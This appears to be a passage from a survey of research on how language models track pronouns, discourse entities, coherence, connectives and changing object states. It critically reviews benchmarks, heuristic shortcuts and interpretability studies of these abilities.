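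The evidence is strongest for a separate recency mechanism. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, swapping along the recency directions had the predicted result 99% of the time on sentences designed to isolate recency, compared with 26% and 14% for the directions learned for the other two cues. The directions for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped so much that Trinley and colleagues describe them as behaving like one. Both cues connect a pronoun to an occupation, so a model may store them in the same way. The mixture's success is less impressive than it sounds, since there are only three possible pronouns and each cue can favour a different one. Still, the results suggest that models represent which pronoun the text used for the technician and that cruder cues can outweigh this information.

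### Dogs that exist and cats that don't

The tests so far all assume that the people in the text exist. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, asked whether models can identify which things a text has introduced. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3 (about 175 billion parameters).

They first compared pairs like *Michael baked a cake* and *Michael didn't bake a cake*, followed by *and it was the best thing at the picnic*. To make the two contexts comparable, they measured the probability of this continuation relative to a neutral one, *and it's not a big deal*. The models nearly always favoured the reference to the cake more when there was a cake. They did the same for *managed to bake* and *failed to bake*, but were at chance on *I know that* and *I doubt that*. (People were inconsistent on the last pair too, since *It is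 very noisy at night* can be a reason for doubting that someone bought a pet rat.)

A model could pass the cake test by using the heuristic that *it* seldom refers to anything after a negation. Schuster and Linzen therefore put two nouns in each context, only one of which introduced something that a later sentence could refer to, and compared continuations such as *The dog follows him* and *The cat follows him*. They wrote every context in four orders, so the test can detect several heuristics at once.

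| Context | Correct | Always *the dog* | Last noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat.* | dog | dog | cat ✗ | dog |
| *John owns a cat but he doesn't own a dog.* | cat | dog ✗ | dog ✗ | cat |
| *John doesn't own a cat but he owns a dog.* | dog | dog | dog | cat ✗ |
| *John doesn't own a dog but he owns a cat.* | cat | dog ✗ | cat | dog ✗ |

Each heuristic gets half the contexts right but never all four. Most models did better than chance when Schuster and Linzen scored each context separately, but far worse when a model had to get all four right. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four contexts for 52.3% of the items. GPT-3 did this for only 7%, but it still got all four contexts right for just over half of the items. People were right on almost all the items.

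A model that guessed would pass all four orders only one time in sixteen, so GPT-3 clearly had some sensitivity to negation. Schuster and Linzen argue that this sensitivity was not systematic, because a speaker who understands *doesn't own a cat* understands it in either half of a sentence.

The mistakes also appeared in text the models wrote. Schuster and Linzen had the two largest models continue each context with a sentence starting with *the*. About 22% of GPT-2's continuations and 21% of GPT-3's referred to the thing that didn't exist. For example, GPT-3 wrote about the bag after *Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag*.

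### One dog or two

*LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) tests which part of this knowledge is missing by dividing it into four requirements. A phrase like *the dog* requires that the text has introduced a dog (existence) and only one (uniqueness). *The dogs* requires more than one (plurality). Each new use of *a dog* normally introduces a new dog (novelty). The test uses four contexts with two continuations each.

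| Context | *The dog is very cute.* | *The dogs are very cute.* |
|---|---|---|
| *John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog.* | Fine | Odd |
| *John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog.* | Fine | Odd |
| *John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too.* | Odd | Fine |
| *John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either.* | Odd | Odd |

A model should give each of the three fine combinations a higher probability than each of the five odd ones, which makes 15 comparisons. Zhu and Frank tested five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and two OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also had 80 people rate the same texts from 1 to 7, and excluded four who failed control questions.

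The models almost always preferred *the dog* after a text with one dog rather than none, and they preferred *the dogs* when there were two. They did poorly with *the dog* after a text with two dogs. People judged this worse 75% of the time than *the dog* after a text in which only John has a dog, but of the seven models, only the largest Llama 3 did better than chance. Larger models were not consistently better, since the larger Llama 2 models did worse than the smaller ones on one of these comparisons.

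Zhu and Frank consider two explanations. The models might not have learned that *the dog* requires a single dog, or they might have learned this but fail to distinguish John's dog from Mark's dog. Zhu and Frank first argue for the second explanation by noting that the models preferred *the dog* to *the dogs* after a text with one dog. This is weak evidence, because a model that had learned only that *the dogs* requires several dogs would have the same preference.

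Zhu and Frank's second experiment separates the explanations better by changing the context to *John owns a dog and Mark owns a different dog*. A model without the uniqueness requirement should not improve, since it would accept *the dog* however many dogs there were. A model that had treated the two dogs as one should improve, and the models did improve significantly. Stating the number of dogs explicitly had the same effect. Zhu and Frank conclude that the models lack the novelty requirement, perhaps because they treat two identical phrases as referring to one entity.

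One result doesn't fit this conclusion well. The models almost always gave *the dogs* a higher probability after *John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too* than after a text with one dog, which they should not have done if they had simply merged the dogs. They may have treated one dog and two dogs as both possible, which would make both *the dog* and *the dogs* fairly probable. Word association could also contribute, because a second mention of *dog* may make both *dog* and *dogs* more likely.

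### Nearer things are easier to refer to

Distance may also have contributed to the weakness with two dogs. When only one person in the text had a dog, every model preferred *the dog* more often when the dog was in the second clause, closer to that phrase. The text with two dogs always has one in the second clause, while the text in which only John owns a dog has it in the first, so a preference for nearby dogs favours the wrong answer. The models did do better when the comparison text also had its dog in the second clause.

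People also preferred the nearer dog for most of the sentences but, unlike the models, they still noticed when there was one more dog than the description allowed. Zhu and Frank also reanalysed Schuster and Linzen's data and found that models did better when the clause that introduced the dog came second, which may partly explain why the models failed to get all four orders right.

*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of distance in longer texts, using descriptions instead of pronouns. In one story a mechanic kicks a metal chair, and many sentences later the text mentions *the metal furniture*. People read such a description more slowly when the object was mentioned further back, and faster when the text's title draws attention to that object. In four of the five open models, surprisal rose and fell in the same way.

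People also slow down when the text contains a rival that is a typical piece of furniture, such as a wooden desk. Zhang and colleagues varied the rival and how typical the original object was, and none of the models showed the full human pattern. The researchers suggest that a general preference for recent words could produce the effects of distance, whereas interference from a rival requires candidates to compete in memory. The study had only 16 to 19 texts per experiment and no significance tests, so it can't firmly establish either point.

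### Reference after *every*, *not* and *or*

*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the successor to LIEDER, tests whether a model knows how far into a text a pronoun can still refer to an entity. *A farmer worked in the field* can continue with *He dreamed of the harvest*, but *Every farmer worked in the field* can't, because it is not about a particular farmer. The study tested four Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and the same two OpenAI models. The Llama models got about 75% of these comparisons right, while people were almost perfect.

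Models had more trouble with negation. *It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow* means that there is a cow, so *It was away on the meadow* can follow. Two Llama models nevertheless gave this continuation a higher probability after the single negation, *The farmer didn't own a cow*. When the researchers added *In fact* to the start of the continuation, most models did better with the double negation, but every model now gave the continuation a higher probability when there was no cow than when there was one. People's preferences hardly changed.

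Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the models rely on particular words. But they added up surprisal over the whole continuation, including *in fact*, which is a natural way to follow a denial. The reversal may therefore show only that *in fact* was more predictable after a negative sentence, not that the models allowed *it* to refer to a nonexistent cow. Measuring surprisal from *it* onwards would have avoided this problem.

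Their result for *or* supports the same conclusion without this flaw. *Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian* means the same with or without *either*. With *either*, the models distinguished this sentence almost perfectly from the odd *There was no manuscript, and it was hidden by the librarian*, but without it they were around chance. People preferred the *or* sentence in both cases.

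Zhu and colleagues could not run the tests on GPT-4o because it is closed. The failures in their paper and in Zhu and Frank's therefore come from models with at most 70 billion parameters or from older OpenAI models, and may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026. Schuster and Linzen found that larger models were more systematic, but the results for the two dogs show that size alone didn't always help.

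## Coherent order and connecting words

A text can refer to every person and thing correctly and still be incoherent, because its sentences are in the wrong order or because *although* joins two statements that don't conflict. To test whether models are sensitive to coherence, researchers usually give them a coherent text and a spoiled version and check which one they score higher. But spoiling a text may leave traces that a model can detect without following the text.

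### Choosing the right ending

The Story Cloze Test, which Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues published in 2016, consists of four-sentence stories, each with two possible endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work and then confesses that he likes her. In the right ending, she gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is *John was happy about being rejected*.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues had the same crowd worker write both endings to a story, so a writer's personal style couldn't give the answer away. Each ending had to make sense on its own, and other workers checked that only one fitted the story. People score 100% on the test, but nine simple baselines scored close to chance, and for about a year no published system passed 60%.

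Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4% accuracy with a simple classifier that saw only the endings, not the stories. It used an ending's length, its short sequences of characters, and its short sequences of words, with part-of-speech tags in place of most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The workers had evidently written differently when asked for a wrong ending. Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns, while wrong endings more often began with a name and used negative words like *hates*.

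The classifier learned these habits from 3,366 labelled endings. A language model that simply compares the probabilities of two endings hasn't learned them, but some endings are more probable than others whatever the story. Schwartz and colleagues corrected for this with the ratio

P(ending | story) / P(ending)

In this invented example, the wrong ending has lower surprisal than the right one after the story, but the story lowers the right ending's surprisal more than it lowers the wrong one's.

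| Ending | Surprisal after the story | Surprisal on its own | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 bits | 50 bits | 10 bits |
| Wrong | 36 bits | 38 bits | 2 bits |

An LSTM they trained on complete stories chose the right ending 55% of the time by probability alone and 67.7% of the time by the ratio. The ratio removes the advantage of common endings, but the model could still use word association, since a story about a date makes any sentence about dating more predictable. The smallest GPT-2 scored 61% in the study by Beyer and colleagues, lower than the classifier that was not given the stories.

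Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to fix the test with new stories. Some workers wrote a right and a wrong ending under tighter rules about length, subject and tone. Others edited a story's real last sentence until the story stopped making sense. They could not change the sentence's length by more than three words or simply add *not*. Neither method helped much by itself, because a new classifier that saw only the endings still scored 70.9% and 69.5%. The final version used the edited endings and kept only stories on which three further workers agreed.

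| System | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best earlier system, using events, sentiment and topic | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

The previously best system scored lower than a classifier that ignores the story, so it had probably been relying on the endings too. The revised test still contains stylistic cues, and a score in the low sixties on it is not evidence that a model understands stories.

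Giving question writers better instructions at the start may work better than repairing a test later. COPA's question writers had to be brief and avoid names and slang. On this earlier test about everyday causes, Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored only 53.2%, though the low score may be partly because COPA has only 1,000 questions.

### Telling the original order from a shuffled one

Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the shuffle test in 2008. A system gets a document and a copy with the sentences in random order, and must identify the original. Both versions contain the same sentences, so the wording that revealed the correct Story Cloze endings can't help.

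A system can still learn to recognise shuffling instead of coherence. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a large RoBERTa model for the test on *Wall Street Journal* articles, and after ten minutes of training it scored 97.8%. Their paper, *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, argues that the model had probably learned features specific to shuffled text. It doesn't identify those features, but its own example suggests one. After shuffling, a story about two friends in a park opens with *Jesse on the other hand prefers tea*, and a reader can tell that this sentence doesn't belong at the start without following the story.

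They proposed two changes. One is to test only models that have never trained on shuffled text, by checking whether they assign a higher probability to the original or the shuffled version. The medium-sized GPT-2 averaged 92.9% this way on news articles, legal bills and Reddit posts. Models tested this way can't rely on habits learned from the test itself, but they could still pass by checking only whether each sentence fits the one before it.

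The other change is to shuffle blocks of sentences, which makes that check less useful. A 20-sentence document has 19 pairs of adjacent sentences. Shuffling single sentences separates nearly all of these pairs, while shuffling blocks of five separates at most three. The table gives accuracy for three block sizes.

| Reader and text | Single sentences | Blocks of 3 | Blocks of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
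| People, news | 97.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2 medium, news | 95.3% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2 medium, legal bills | 98.7% | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, Reddit | 89.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-2 medium, average | 94.5% | 84.2% | 77.9% |

Laban and colleagues compare human accuracy of about 95% with the model's, which falls to 78%. This exaggerates the difference, because people read only the news articles, while most of the model's average decline came from Reddit posts. On the news articles, the gap with blocks of five sentences was about nine points. The decline is consistent with the model depending on neighbouring sentences, but large blocks also give any reader fewer clues. People took about 40% longer over blocks of three to five sentences than over smaller ones.

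Shuffling only the earlier sentences had reduced the smallest GPT-2 to chance on stories. When Beyer and colleagues did the same with conversations, the model's score fell only from 96% to 72%, so the earlier turns did affect its predictions.

Larger models can also put all the sentences of a text back in order, which is harder. In *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), a collection of 52 discourse datasets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 restored the exact order of 77.1% of five-sentence stories, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini restored 75.7%. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. The stories come from the collection behind the Story Cloze Test, which has been public since 2016, so the models may have seen some of them in training. GPT-5-mini restored only 23.0% of film plots, which are much longer. But the best system with special training restored only 25.8%, so the task itself accounts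 for much of the difficulty.

### One suite for each kind of link

Shuffling a text disrupts pronouns, connecting words and the order of events together, so a model's score doesn't show which of these the model responded to. Beyer and colleagues therefore built separate test suites for different kinds of links between sentences. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and the medium-sized DialoGPT, a GPT-2 with further training on Reddit conversations. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model assigned higher surprisal to the less coherent version. Guessing would score 50%.

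| Link | More coherent | Less coherent | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fits the reason | The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because *the councilmen feared violence* | ... because *the demonstrators feared violence* | 59% | 57% |
| Mentioning someone again | There's a man at the top of the ladder. *You can't see him yet* | *You can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet* | 42–56% | 36–51% |
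| Speakers' consistency | One speaker is a nurse, another a kindergarten teacher | One speaker claims to be both | not tested | 59% |

All these scores are low, but some suites give better evidence of failure than others. The first suite measures only the words *feared violence*, which are the same in both versions, so their frequency can't decide the answer. A model has to connect the fear with the refusal, and neither model did so reliably.

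Scoring the second suite by average surprisal is a problem because repeated phrases are easy to predict. When a model has just read *the man at the top of the ladder*, the later words of the repeated phrase lower the average, so repetition could score better even if the model expected a pronoun. The researchers also inspected the speaker suite and found faulty items. One treats volunteering as a nurse and teaching kindergarten as incompatible, though the same person can do both.

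Another suite swaps connectives, words such as *because*, *since* and *although* that express how two statements are related. It takes sentences from European Parliament debates, replaces the connective with another, and measures the surprisal of what follows. When the original was *since* in its sense of time, GPT-2's surprisal was higher after the swap in 94 to 98% of cases. It did much worse on some other swaps. When *since* replaced *as* (meaning "because"), surprisal was higher only 28% of the time.

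The swap in that last result barely changes the meaning, because *since* can also mean "because". The same is true of seven of the eight swaps on which GPT-2 scored below 50%, so most of its low scores are weak evidence that it misunderstands connectives. Its high scores are hard to interpret too, because a swap can break the grammar as well as the logic. In one item, *since* replaces *however* between two commas, which is ungrammatical whatever the sentence is about.

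### A default connective

Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, tested language models on natural text and on controlled pairs. They first hid the connective in 17,476 newspaper passages and had versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a related model) choose the missing word from 66 candidates. The models chose the original word 42 to 66% of the time, far above chance.

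The average combined very different results. BERT and RoBERTa got 73 to 79% right where the text added one statement to another, as *and* does, but only 20 to 34% where the second statement was a result of the first. Their wrong answers were very often *and*, which fits almost anywhere and so is a good guess for a model that hasn't identified how the statements are related.

The controlled test had 30 pairs, adapted from an experiment on human readers. For example, Mr Brown needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. In one version he then heads for the optician, which calls for *so* or *therefore*. In the other he heads for the shoe shop, which calls for *however* or a similar word. The two versions are otherwise almost identical.

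| Model | *However* versions right | *So* versions right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| ALBERT, base size | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, large | 43% | 67% | 10% |
| ALBERT, largest | 57% | 70% | 30% |

Guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time. In each of the first two rows, the two separate scores add up to 100%, and the model never got a whole pair right. Each model must therefore have chosen the same kind of connective for both versions of every pair, regardless of where Mr Brown was going.

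Scoring by pairs means a model can't succeed by always choosing the same connective. It could still succeed by word association, choosing *so* whenever the destination goes with the item in the previous sentence, as *optician* goes with *glasses*. These models failed even though that cue was available.

Pandia and colleagues also tested models on how *and* often implies *and then*. Every model again scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This result is weaker evidence, because the test sentences are long and awkward, and the expected answers come from linguistic theory rather than from people who read the same sentences.

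### Connectives between invented words

A model can often choose the right connective because it knows the facts. For example, a model that knows the climates of Dubai and New York hardly needs to understand *because* to choose it in *Because I hate snow, I prefer Dubai to New York*. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model the connective and has it infer the facts. From *Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes*, a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. Since wugs don't exist, the model can't have learned this from its training text.

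The benchmark has 740 such statements, which use 41 connectives, and presents each one in 12 different prompts. Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on yes/no questions. Thirteen models scored at least five points above chance on causal connectives like *because*. On concessive connectives like *although*, which signal that something happened against expectation, every model scored at chance. Neither larger size nor instruction training reliably helped. A model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning beat its two sister models on everything except concession, but only it could reason in writing before answering.

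Invented words prevent a model from relying on factual knowledge, but other words in the sentence can still provide a cue. For example, a model could ignore the connective and answer "yes" after *love* and "no" after *hate*.

| Statement | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | Answer from *love* or *hate* alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.* | Yes | Yes |
| *Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.* | No | No |
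| *Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.* | No | Yes ✗ |
| *Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.* | Yes | No ✗ |

This rule gets every causal item in the table right and every concessive one wrong, so good scores on *because* items alone don't show that a model understands the word. The study didn't test the rule, but some results fit it. When *although* or *even though* came first in the sentence, many models scored below chance, as they would if they partly relied on *love* and *hate*.

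Brubaker and colleagues tested two heuristics on questions about which of two invented festivals started first. One of them, always choosing the festival mentioned first in the statement, scores 92.5% on connectives like *before* and *then* but only 56.4% on connectives like *after* and *once*. A model's high score on the first group is therefore weak evidence that it understands the connectives unless it also does well on the second.

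When the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, such as *mangoes* and *kale*, scores rose and larger models did better than smaller ones. Much of the apparent improvement with size on ordinary tests of connectives may therefore come from better knowledge of the world. Models still did worst on concession. People also find concession harder to process than cause, though they do understand *although*.

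Newer and larger systems also struggle to name the relation between two statements. In Li and Carenini's tests, GPT-5-mini chose the right label out of 17 in 36 to 57% of cases, depending on the theory behind the labels, while much smaller, specially trained systems reached 65 to 83%. But a model may use *although* correctly without being able to label the relation it signals.

### A small circuit for discourse relations

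Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, searched GPT-2 medium for the parts that respond to connectives. They gave the model the start of a text and two possible continuations. After *Bob is hungry, so*, it should choose *he goes to the canteen*, and after *Bob is hungry, but*, it should choose *the canteen is closed*. Only the connective changes, so it must cause any change in the model's choice. A model that always chose the continuation most closely associated with hunger would give the same answer both times.

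The components of a Transformer pass information to one another along a large number of connections. To find the important ones, Miao and Kan ran the model on the *but* version and estimated how far its choice would move if one connection carried its value from the *so* version instead. They ranked the connections by this effect, restored the top ones together, and measured

faithfulness = D(restored) / D(full model on the *so* version)

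where D is the model's score for *he goes to the canteen* minus its score for *the canteen is closed*. If D is 5 on the *so* version and −5 on the *but* version (invented numbers), faithfulness starts at −100%. It reaches 90% when the restored connections bring D up to 4.5.

Averaged over 13 relations, about 200 connections (0.2% of the total) were enough to reach roughly 90%. The same number of random connections had almost no effect. A circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something (*Mary gave a beer to* John) levelled off at around 50%, so general machinery for predicting words doesn't explain the whole result. But for relations like *and*, that circuit did about as well as the discourse ones.

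The 90% measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not how well the model understands discourse. GPT-2 got only about 80% of the items right, even after extra training on the task. Much of each circuit is also not specific to its relation, since any two of the 13 circuits share 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections.

The model may also be matching the connective with the wording of the continuation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative continuations to suit particular connectives, so sentences after *but* may tend to contain words like *closed*. A baseline that saw only the connective and the two continuations, without the mention of Bob's hunger, would test how well this cue alone predicts the answer, much like the classifier that saw only story endings.

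Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, make matching of this kind harder. Their models fill a blank with *able* or *unable*. *She breaks rules, so she was \_\_ to join the team* needs *unable*, and *yet* in place of *so* makes it *able*. Changing *breaks* to *did not break* reverses both answers. No single word settles the answer, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters still scored 0.96 out of 1, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.80. (The score, F1, combines how many answers of each kind are right with how many the model finds.)

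They then swapped activations between the *so* and *yet* versions of the same sentence. Swaps at the connective changed the answer in the early and middle layers. Swaps at the last word of the prompt changed it only from around layer 15 of 32 onward. The model seems to register the connective first and combine it with the rest of the sentence later.

A counting rule could produce the same answers. It would add one for *yet*, one for *not* and one for a verb with a negative meaning, then choose *able* if the total is even and *unable* if it is odd. This gets all the sentence types in the study right without using any knowledge of why breaking rules would keep someone off a team. A conflict item would be *He slept until noon, so he was \_\_ to catch the morning train*, where the count is zero, so the rule would choose *able*, but the answer is *unable*.

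## Keeping track of where things are in a text

Many texts introduce a discourse entity and then describe changes to it. Researchers call the ability to follow these changes entity tracking. For example, if a recipe says to put eggs, sugar and flour in a bowl and mix them, a reader knows what is in the bowl even if later sentences mention only the batter.

The obvious way to keep track of where things are is to represent the whole situation and update it after every sentence. A crude alternative is to repeat whatever the text first said about each thing, which is right whenever nothing has changed. Experiments on language models have found strategies that differ from both.

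### Beakers that mostly stay the same

In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained a probe to read the states of objects from the activations of two language models, T5 and BART. The texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions, such as pouring one beaker into another. The probe got 75 to 76% of the states right, which suggested that the models were tracking the changes.

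Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed these results in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, often after an instruction like *Drain the fourth beaker*, from which alone the answer can be read.

| Beakers | Share of the test | Probe's accuracy |
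|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 12.4% | 3.1% |

The probe failed on nearly every beaker whose state depended on both the description and the instructions. A second experiment, on text-based games, had a similar weakness. The probe scored 96.9%, but a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the training data would have scored 88.5%.

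### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster then designed a test in which no single word reveals the answer and objects have no usual place, unlike eggs, which often go in bowls. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to 12 changes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as *Box 6 contains*. In one example, the glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, the guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6, milk goes into Box 4, and the mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3. The table shows how two crude rules perform on four of the boxes.

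| Box | At the start | At the end | Repeat the start | Name everything mentioned with the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bell | bell | right | right |
| 5 | disk, wire | disk, wire, gift | ✗ | right |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg | ✗ | ✗ |
| 6 | glass, knife | knife, guitar | ✗ | ✗ |

An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster compared the models with a baseline that names up to three objects at random from the sentences that mention the box. They also reported accuracy by the number of changes to the box. A follow-up, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), explains that the number of changes matters because a model can answer correctly about an unchanged box by copying its first description.

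GPT-3 and two sizes of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. Only a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, consistently beat the baseline, and after seven changes it still got more than a quarter of the boxes right. Kim and Schuster also compared six GPT models and found that the three trained on large amounts of program code did better than the three trained mainly on text. They speculate that training on code helps because programmers have to keep track of the values of variables.

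The GPT-3.5 model also did almost as well when the examples in its prompt shared hardly any words with the test, so it met the criterion of not depending on particular words. After extra training, T5 did the task almost perfectly, even with objects it had not seen in that training, but its accuracy fell substantially when the test described the boxes in different words.

Even so, a model can solve the basic version without following the changes in order. Each sentence about an object says where it now is, or that it is gone, so the model only needs the last sentence that mentions the guitar to know where the guitar is. Two harder versions of the task are conflict items for this last-mention rule. One includes instructions to move the contents of a box without naming them. In the other, *the brain* may refer to a big brain or a small one, depending on which is in the box at the time. The GPT-3.5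 model beat the baseline on both, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of changes grew.

### Attaching objects to places

Before a model can follow changes, it has to connect each object with its box, a step researchers call binding. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how this can work. The model marks each entity by its order among entities of the same type, such as first or second character. It stores a copy of the mark with the information it will need later. When a question comes, it forms the same mark again and retrieves the information stored with the matching copy.

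Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether models use only order. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the second text into the first. The model's new answer shows what those activations contained.

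| What the activations carry | New answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| The word in the question: *Ann* | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: *pie* | pie |

With 20 pairs in the list, the model used position to choose its answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs. The model relied more on the other two mechanisms there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the model they analysed in most detail, a formula combining all three mechanisms matched the probabilities of the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

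The model uses position, a cue about order, to find the right entry in a list, which is less crude than a rule like "choose the last object". But entries get confused. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) attributes this to the internal addresses of the facts, which crowd together in the middle of a list. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) treats binding by position as a shortcut. It found that models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched the content itself, a strategy that should work for a list of any length.

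### One box at a time

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used a reworded boxes task to study what happens when the boxes' contents change. They trained probes on the activations at the last word before the answer, which is *the* in *Box 1 contains the*. If a model updated a representation of all the boxes, probes should be able to read the location of every object there. These are the results for CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, counting only objects that the text mentions.

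| What the probe has to say about each object | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which box it is in, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether it is in the box in question | near 0.9 | 0.5 |

The score of 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most objects are not in the box in question and a probe that always predicted "no" would also score well. A better measure is the share of objects in the box that the probes found. Probes at *the* found 63% of these objects, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. For probes at the box numbers in earlier sentences, these figures were only 29% and 13%. So the model seems to work out the contents of a box only when the text requires them.

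It also doesn't seem to go through the changes in order at that point. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant sentences in parallel. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

However, failing to read something from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the activations at a word can hold the address the model later uses to find a value, even if they don't contain the value.

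*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) supports the same conclusion with causal interventions. In the paper's example, Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text swaps the contents. A model that updated its representation of the boxes as it read would link the sock to Box R straight after the swap. But in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, changing the activations had more effect at the end of the text, where the answer is due, than at the end of the swap sentence. The models retrieved *sock* from its first mention in the text. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

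Working out what is in a box only when asked is not in itself a heuristic, because the method gives the right answer for any text as long as the model combines the sentences correctly. A person with the text in front of them could also ignore the boxes until a question came up and then look back through the sentences. Kim and Schuster consider such a person the fair comparison, since a Transformer can look back at every word.

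### A tag on the removed object

Tang and colleagues found that *remove* is where the combining goes wrong. They worked this out in three steps.

1. They compared how highly a model ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence removing it. Removing an apple from the box in question pushed *apple* down the ranking relative to other objects. Removing it from a different box also pushed it down, though less.
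2. They trained probes to say whether a given object had never been in a given box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In a sentence such as *Remove the jar from Box 2*, this was readable both at *jar* and at the box number, and slightly better at the number.
3. They erased the information the probes used at one of these words, in one layer at a time, and let the model answer. Erasing it at *jar* in an early layer made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect.

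The model therefore uses the tag on the object, which suppresses the object everywhere, whichever box the sentence named. The information at the box number is another case of something a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

The rule amounts to "name the objects that belong in this box, except any that the text has removed from any box". It is a heuristic because it ignores which box the object came out of. In the original boxes task, no two objects have the same name and nobody removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. The rule therefore always works there, so scores on that task could not have revealed the tag.

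Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict failures, and wrote 300 sentences for each of three situations. The table shows how often the model wrongly dropped the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the tag brought it back.

| Text | Right answer | With the tag | Dropped, 13 billion | Dropped, 70 billion | Restored, 13 billion | Restored, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
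| The hat is in Box 3. *Remove the hat from Box 0.* What is in Box 3? | hat | nothing | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Box 0 has a pill, and Box 3 has a jar and a pill. *Remove the pill from Box 0.* What is in Box 3? | jar, pill | jar | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Box 0 has an apple. The peach comes out of Box 1 and then goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | apple, peach | apple | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

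Models failed most often on the least clear test. If someone says to remove the hat from a box that has no hat in it, a cooperative reader may decide that they meant the other box. Tang and colleagues did not test people, so dropping the hat may not always be a mistake. The pills are better evidence because the instruction specifies exactly which pill to remove. The failure resembles the models' trouble with John's dog and Mark's dog, where they seemed to treat two things with the same name as one.

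Erasing the tag matters to the argument because the smaller model is bad at the boxes task in general and could drop an object for many reasons. Without examples in the prompt, it got only 5% of boxes right after one change. Erasing the tag restored the hat or the pill in about two thirds of the failures or more, which suggests that the tag caused most of them. The restoration figures are for the layer that worked best, so they slightly overstate the effect.

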